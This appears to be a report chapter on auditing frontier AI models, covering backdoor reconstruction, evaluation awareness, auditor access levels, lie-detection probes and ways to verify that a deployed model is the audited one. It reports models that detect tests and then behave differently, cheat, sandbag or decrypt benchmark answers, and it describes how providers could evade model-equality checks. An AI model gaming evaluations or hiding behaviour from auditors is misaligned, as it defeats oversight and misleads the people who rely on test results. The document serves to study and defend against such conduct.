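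*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that the threat is narrower still. Many attackers plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, and Kaneko considered cases where the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on those examples. If training can teach a model this rule from a certain number of examples, anyone can learn it from that many examples by using the same training procedure. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

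This is of limited help to an auditor, who usually starts without any examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the random numbers.

Some defences against hidden behaviour don't require detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a developer could prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, provided someone also certifies the random numbers. A defender can also add random noise to each input so that small alterations lose their effect, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the alterations can be.

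### When a model recognises the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, real use itself becomes an activation condition, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal that condition.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In an invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer claims it schemes in less than 10 per cent of real use. If the gap is −20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25 per cent and the claim is false.

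They also proved that an average score can't reveal the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. One model might always show a behaviour in tests and never in use, and another might show it half the time in both. If an auditor mixes the two settings equally, both models score 50 per cent, so the auditor has to measure each setting separately.

Models recognise tests fairly often. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26 per cent of problems in a common coding benchmark and in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding. The figure was below 1 per cent in real conversations from users who had agreed to the research. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized", so an auditor who only reads transcripts will undercount it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models,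 Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Recognising a test can raise a model's capability score as well as lower it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a web-research benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers.

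The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar finding from Anthropic. When the company altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its stated awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it.

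A small experiment suggests that newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This comparison used a single environment, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

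Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Since the gap can go either way, auditors can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from a good result.

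Outside evaluators have had to limit their conclusions because models may recognise that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

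Developers disclose more about how often evaluation awareness occurs than about how it affects behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Such a score is supposed to mean that awareness influenced a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

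A successful break-in during a test is evidence of ability, whether or not the model recognised the test. Claims that a behaviour is absent or rare need more support. With white-box access, an auditor can try to suppress the model's recognition of the test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An auditor can also compare test results with behaviour in real use, which OpenAI has begun to track for its own models. To do this, an outsider would need the developer's records of how people use the model.

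## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

An auditor can read a model's activations or fine-tune it only if the developer agrees. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot examine a model rigorously. To their knowledge, developers had given outside auditors of the leading proprietary models little more than this access.

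A main argument against relying on black-box audits, in which auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs, is that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they tend to miss jailbreaks and backdoors. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a question about a pathogen gets a refusal, they may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. And a developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

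White-box access lets auditors use stronger methods. They can search for a successful attack instead of guessing, using gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect the output. They can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out dormant abilities. In "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Their conclusion is milder than the title. They ask auditors to disclose what access they had, and say that audits needing more scrutiny should have more access.

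The blogger mathbabe, who audits algorithms professionally, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is a job for engineers. In audits, mathbabe uses all the available records of how a system has treated real people, and holds that the system's internal reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

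This works well for an algorithm that has already made thousands of decisions about patients or job applicants. It works much less well for dangerous capabilities, because an unreleased model has no record of past decisions, and the auditor needs to know what a determined attacker could do with it.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) took a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for any audit. One of their reasons was that black-box results are sure to reflect a system's behaviour in practice. Models that recognise when they are being tested have since undermined that argument.

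### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, two groups tried to replace the distinction between black-box and white-box access with more detailed scales. Stephen Casper co-authored both papers.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. Each level includes the access given at the one before. The cost estimates are very rough.

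| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with classifiers on or off; written reasoning; some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; removal of all safeguards; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
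| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The lower two levels can catch mistakes but probably not fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. After three weeks of API testing, the auditor might report finding no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. In the invented Heron case, an AAL-1 auditor might have accepted the figure of 50 attempts, while an AAL-2 auditor would have had a good chance of noticing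 that 18 of them never really began.

At AAL-3, the auditor also tracks how the company uses its computing power, which makes it hard to hide a large training run. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company or a country is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its forecast was that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were clearly too short for a typical AAL-1 audit, and METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 were at best at the short end of the range for one.

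### Access levels for dangerous-capability tests

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with three access levels (ALs), which cover the model, information about it and the time available. Each level includes the previous one.

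| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to helpful-only versions and earlier snapshots; written reasoning; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; classifier responses | Activations and gradients; custom training objectives; direct access to classifiers |
| Information | Dual-use topics in the training data; system prompt; how well safeguards perform; brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings for tools | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; classifier thresholds |
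| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results. Even AL1 would have been an improvement for many evaluators. Apollo and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly within developers' reach. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, and others could read the EU code differently.

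Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run only the tests they already have. They can't build new tools for the model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons, so a low score may mean only that they ran out of time.

Token probabilities let an evaluator measure rare answers that sampling can miss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 2 per cent of the time. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has a 13 per cent chance of never seeing the correct one, whereas an evaluator with token probabilities can read the 2 per cent directly. Measuring the chance of success this way is much harder for long tasks, such as breaking into a network, where success depends on thousands of choices.

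The numbers in the two schemes don't correspond exactly. An AAL-1 auditor sees the model's scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access and don't include in AL1. The higher AALs also cover the company's decisions and culture, while the ALs apply to tests of a single model. An auditor who reports "level 1 access" should therefore say which scale they mean.

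### The industry's view

Developers describe a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out practices among its member companies and lists three purposes for such assessments.

An assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing their design or checking the reasoning that leads from the results to a release decision. An assessor can also test the model's safety in other ways, including attacks on its safeguards, which the forum calls robustness assessment. Outside experts can supplement the developer's team, for instance when a biosecurity specialist designs a test that the company lacks the knowledge to write.

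A company that hires an outside specialist to help with testing may get better tests, but nobody has checked the company's claims. A system card that mentions "third-party assessment" without stating its purpose could lead readers to think someone has.

The forum describes the limits of each method. Repeating a test requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and even then a model's results vary from run to run. A review of a test's design can't catch errors that occur when the test runs, such as Heron's simulated network failing to start. A review of documents shows how the developer intended the safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work under stress. Testing safeguards by attacking them depends on the testers' skill, and people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release.

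The forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. This is a normal security principle, but it leaves open who decides what is necessary. Developers have an interest in defining that narrowly, and auditors often can't know what they need until they have started looking. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access. If a company refuses access without good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

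Companies have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Measuring what each resource contributes

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps, and whether more data or computing power can replace it. For each of three audit tasks, they trained probes, in this case small neural networks, to act as the auditor. They then varied three things:

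- **Access** began with the model's output. The next step added the numerical scores behind the output, and later steps added the hidden layers (the stages of calculation inside the model), starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data** meant the number of queries or transcripts available to the probe.
- **Computing power** meant the size of the probe, measured in parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns.

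The researchers trained and tested probes for every combination, 64 times each with different random choices. This required the right answers and full access to the models. An auditor in the field has neither, so the method is a way to plan audits in advance. A better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
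| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

For fairness, data and computing power mattered most. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access reduced it by 1 to 3.

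The outputs contain the information an auditor needs for this task, and the main difficulty is random variation. If an auditor compares the shares of yes answers in two groups, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 50 percentage points with two answers from each group, but is at most 10 points with 50 from each.

The benefit of larger probes may be partly an artefact of how narrow the smallest ones were. With 100 queries, the smallest probes had to pass 5,450 input numbers through layers one neuron wide, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are degenerate. An auditor who only wants to subtract one average from another needs hardly any computing power.

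The simulated developer cheated by manipulating answers. For example, when the auditor asked about one person, the developer might report the model's answer for a similar person who got the opposite result with about the same confidence. The researchers measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

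With only yes-or-no outputs, the probes scored about 0.5 no matter how much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

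The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In an earlier version of the experiment, the developer chose the most similar person with the opposite result as a substitute, ignoring the model's confidence. These substitutes were borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and a probe that could see the scores caught nearly all of them. In both versions, the developer gave the auditor genuine internal values for the wrong input. A more determined developer might falsify those values too, although faking consistent values across several layers would be harder than changing one answer.

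The four language models were instructed either to be truthful or to deceive, then answered questions about simple facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe used to detect lies received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Even logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best neural probes.

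### How a level curve works

A level curve connects combinations of resources that give the same result, much as a contour line on a map connects points at the same height. The lie-detection results provide an example. These are average AUROC scores for the four language models with the largest probe:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 300 | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
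| Text and word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

An auditor who needs a score of about 0.85 can get it from the text of 1,800 replies, or from 560 replies with word probabilities. A developer that wants to keep the probabilities secret could therefore offer about three times as many replies instead.

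How much extra data an auditor needs to make up for less access depends on the target score. For a score of about 0.81, the auditor needs 300 replies with the probabilities or 560 without them. For 0.92, 100 transcripts are enough if the auditor has access to one hidden layer. Without hidden layers, no number of transcripts in the range tested is enough, including 3,000.

Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another, because some flaws, such as backdoors, remain very hard to find from outside even with full documentation. They also thought that token probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation. The experiments partly support both statements, since data replaced access over part of the range but not beyond it.

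The models differed in ways the averages don't show. With only the text of 3,000 replies and a probe of 2,000 parameters, the score was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator that based a general access rule on Gemma alone would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral needs.

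### Do the results apply to dangerous capabilities?

Goyal and colleagues also tested their lie detectors on kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

One of these tests resembles sandbagging. A user with a stated harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question about biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The reply counts as a lie if it differs from the model's answer under neutral conditions, though some of these differences may be ordinary inconsistency. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Deeper access made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to the lies they were trained on.

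This is a serious problem for auditors, who rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the kind of lie they are looking for. They would have to train a probe on another kind of lie and hope it still worked.

The experiments also left out fine-tuning, which was the auditors' most effective method in the UK AISI sandbagging game, and training data, which the successful teams in the hidden-objectives game had. They also did not vary the length of the audit or the documents an auditor could read. The finding that returns to access diminish quickly therefore applies only to extra hidden layers.

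The results for computing power apply least to audits of dangerous capabilities. These experiments measured computing power by the size of a tiny probe, but in a test of hacking ability it mostly means how long the audited model can work. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser, so an auditor with only enough computing power for two hours would have recorded a failure.

To decide what access it needs, an auditor should ask where the evidence for a developer's claim would appear. If the developer claims that its safeguards let through fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmful requests, the evidence is in the outputs, and the auditor mainly needs data. By the 3/*n* rule, testing about 3,000 representative harmful requests and finding that none get through would support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. If the developer claims that a model is not hiding an ability, the outputs may contain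 no evidence, in which case more queries of the same kind won't help. The auditor then needs a helpful-only version of the model, permission to fine-tune it and enough time to try to draw out the ability.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. This is sensible, but developers could use it to bargain, for example by offering a million free queries in place of access to the model's internals. That would be a generous offer for a fairness audit but nearly useless in a search for hidden abilities.

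### The costs of deeper access

Deeper access creates risks for developers, some of which also affect the public. Thieves could steal an evaluator's list of weaknesses, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a real cyberattack.

Audits can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Black-box access carries such risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary API access to extract training data or to train a competing model on the original model's answers.

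Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. Auditors can use accounts that expire automatically and work in monitored rooms under confidentiality agreements. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

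Some protections can weaken the audit. A developer that logs everything an auditor does learns what the tests are and could train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can't observe. One approach uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that hide data from whoever operates the machine. The nonprofit OpenMined had tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI by January 2026, but only on small systems that were not in production. Another option is to give assessors employee-level access on the developer's premises, although Goyal and colleagues note that outside auditors with less access may be more independent.

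Some audits may require developers to reveal much less than they fear. The lie detectors worked without the weights or even a complete hidden layer. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them from at least 5,120 numbers to 256. Logistic regression on the hidden layer nearest the output scored 0.97 to nearly 1 on the four models after compression, compared with 0.99 to 1 before it. A developer could provide those 256 numbers through an API at far less risk than handing over the model. The auditor would still need some assurance that the numbers came from the model the public uses.

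## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was audited

An audit of one set of weights is not evidence about another, and changes to a model's configuration can undermine a finding even when the weights stay the same. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), developers can alter prompts, filters and tools after release, replace the model with a later checkpoint, or compress it by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The same model name can also refer to different systems on different platforms. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters to GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own interface does not.

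Over 19 months, DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat". If an auditor had tested the model in the first month and identified it only by that name, the audit's findings would soon have applied to a model that customers no longer received.

Abraham and Bucknall looked at the public documents and interfaces of nine model providers. All nine put dates or version numbers on their models, and seven published safety measurements. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, but some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores from several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety document. For example, OpenAI's customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but its GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" without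 specifying which dated versions it covers.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes completely if a single weight changes. A customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. To avoid relying on a provider's label, an auditor can compare the deployed model's outputs with those of the audited model, use hardware that signs a statement of what it runs, or ask for a mathematical proof that the outputs came from the audited model.

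### Comparing outputs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of one model rarely give identical answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole samples of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference copy and to the public service, then counts, for each pair of answers to a prompt, the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two samples is:

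similarity within sample 1 + similarity within sample 2 − 2 × similarity across the samples

Each term is an average over pairs. If both samples come from the same model, answers are as similar across the samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero.

If the audited model answers a question "yes" 90 per cent of the time and the deployed model 60 per cent of the time, and both otherwise answer "no", two answers from the audited model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two answers from the deployed model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

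Chance alone will produce some distance. To allow for this, the auditor can pool the answers, shuffle them into two random groups and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical change, such as quantization, 77.4 per cent of the time. It detected the mildest compression much less often. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when that data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful for auditors, who may not know what kind of data a developer used for further training.

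Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run a reference copy themselves. Eleven services differed from it, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Each test cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty or lower quality, because a provider may have implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded that company.

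With a closed model, the developer has to supply the reference answers. An auditor could save a few thousand during the audit and compare them every month with the public service's answers to the same prompts. The auditor would have to trust that the saved answers came from the audited model and that the developer serves the auditor the same model as other customers.

### How a provider can defeat the comparison

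Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways a provider could avoid detection, such as sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When a quantized model gave a fifth of the answers, the equality test detected the change about 5 per cent of the time, no better than its false alarm rate.

This follows from the formula, in which the distance shrinks to *s*² of its full value when a share *s* of the answers comes from the other model. If a fifth of the answers are replaced, the distance falls to 4 per cent of its full value, or from 0.18 to 0.0072 in the yes-or-no example. The auditor would then need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the difference, which is affordable because each original test costs less than a dollar.

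Collecting more answers doesn't help if the provider recognises the auditor's prompts and sends them to the genuine model. An auditor can make its prompts harder to recognise by using unpublished ones that resemble ordinary requests and sending them from ordinary accounts. The provider's terms may not allow this, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have clauses on competing products that could cover it.

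Cai and colleagues also found weaknesses that exist even when a provider isn't trying to evade detection. On smaller models, the equality test usually missed quantization even when every answer came from the quantized version. Text classifiers can tell different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, but they did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized copy. Asking a model for its name reveals its family at best, and a system prompt can change the reply. Token probabilities are much more sensitive to a change in weights, but they also vary slightly with hardware and software. Anthropic's interface did not provide them in March 2025.

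Researchers have since applied such tests to companies that resell access to models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that the answers from one unofficial service's "GPT-5" differed statistically from the official model's. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a cheap test that also estimates what share of requests a different model answered.

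The choice of prompts matters even more for dangerous capabilities. If a developer switched off its biology classifier, the model would still continue Wikipedia articles in the same way, so the auditor has to include requests that the classifier should block.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software running in its secure enclave, or protected area. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that follows a model from the test to its use:

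1. An enclave starts from a published software image. The chip signs a hash of that image with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. Neither can read the other's material.
3. The enclave computes hashes of the weights, the code and the questions, runs the test and produces a single result.
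4. The chip signs a statement that ties these hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. When a customer uses the model later, a new enclave loads the weights and compares their hash with the log. If the hashes differ, it stops. If they match, each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

The last step is to check that the deployed model is the one that was audited. Without this check, the log would prove only that some model got a certain score.

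Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU). It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but its table shows that this is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost.

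Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which avoid most of this slowdown. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in a GPU enclave, throughput fell by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15 per cent with a single request. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong objection for models that fit on one GPU.

The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers quantized the model. Their enclave can certify that the quantized version was derived from the full model, and they treat an audit of the first as a valid approximation for the second. This step is weak because the quantized model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test and the full model scored 58.9 per cent, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. A developer that serves the full model should have that model audited.

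Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to noze's article on such products, *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 enclave protects against. This matters most when the developer under audit has the machines in its own building.

A developer could change any part of the system that isn't hashed without an auditor noticing. For example, rewriting the system prompt would leave the hash of the weights the same. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design for government grant reviews that also hashes the prompt template and security settings, and compares the hashes with a public list of approved values. For a product like Fable, the list would also need to include the classifiers and the fallback model.

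A signed result also doesn't show that the test was any good. If the developer of the invented Heron model had run its hacking test in an enclave, the chip would have put a valid signature on the misleading result of no successes in 50 attempts.

### A pilot with Google DeepMind

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The earlier trial with Anthropic and UK AISI, described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, had used only the old public model GPT-2 and a few rows of a public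 biology dataset.

The purpose was to keep each side's material secret from the other. Google did not see the prompts, so the prompts could not leak into the training of later models, and the evaluators did not see the weights. Each side had to approve the other's code before it ran. If one side wanted to hide part of its code, the plan was for the enclave to check that the hidden part used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out.

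*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the pilot fell short of this plan. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing.

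Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones used by the public Gemini service. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published a pilot that runs this check on a deployed model. The technical obstacles are larger for the most capable models, which need many GPUs working together, whereas Trask and colleagues used one. But they found that the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

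### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a customer doesn't have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer also produces a proof that the committed model gave this output for this input. The proof encodes the model's calculation as a system of equations, which the customer's computer can check far faster than it could redo the calculation. An output that the committed model didn't produce has a negligible chance of passing, and the customer learns nothing about the weights except that they produced this output for this input.

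Until recently, proving a language model's answers was too slow to be practical. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on Llama 2 7B. At that speed, proving the answers to the 500 prompts in one of Schnabl and colleagues' tests would take more than two days.

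In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype called FlashProve. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, compares the two with zkLLM:

| System | Model | Proving time per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 30.2 picoseconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds | No |
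| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 0.56 picoseconds, counting only active parameters | Yes |

Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware. Maverick also uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so it takes less computation to prove than its size suggests. The FlashProve result is for texts of about 1,000 tokens, and long agent sessions, which matter most for hacking, would be much harder to prove.

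*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve still has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. No company could afford to prove every answer at that rate, but an auditor would need only a sample. Suppose a developer secretly used another model for 5 per cent of its answers, and an auditor chose 100 past answers at random and demanded proofs. The chance that all 100 came from the right model is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 per cent. If a developer had to prove one answer in every 1,000 at 80 times the usual cost, its computing bill would rise by about 8 per cent. The developer would have to keep the exact inputs and random choices behind each answer, and must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick.

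Researchers have also reduced the computation needed for proofs by checking less of the model's calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and did so for a model as large as Llama 2 70B, though in only one run. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* checks one path through the network in milliseconds, but it gives the customer the weights along that path, which the developer of a closed model would be unlikely to accept.

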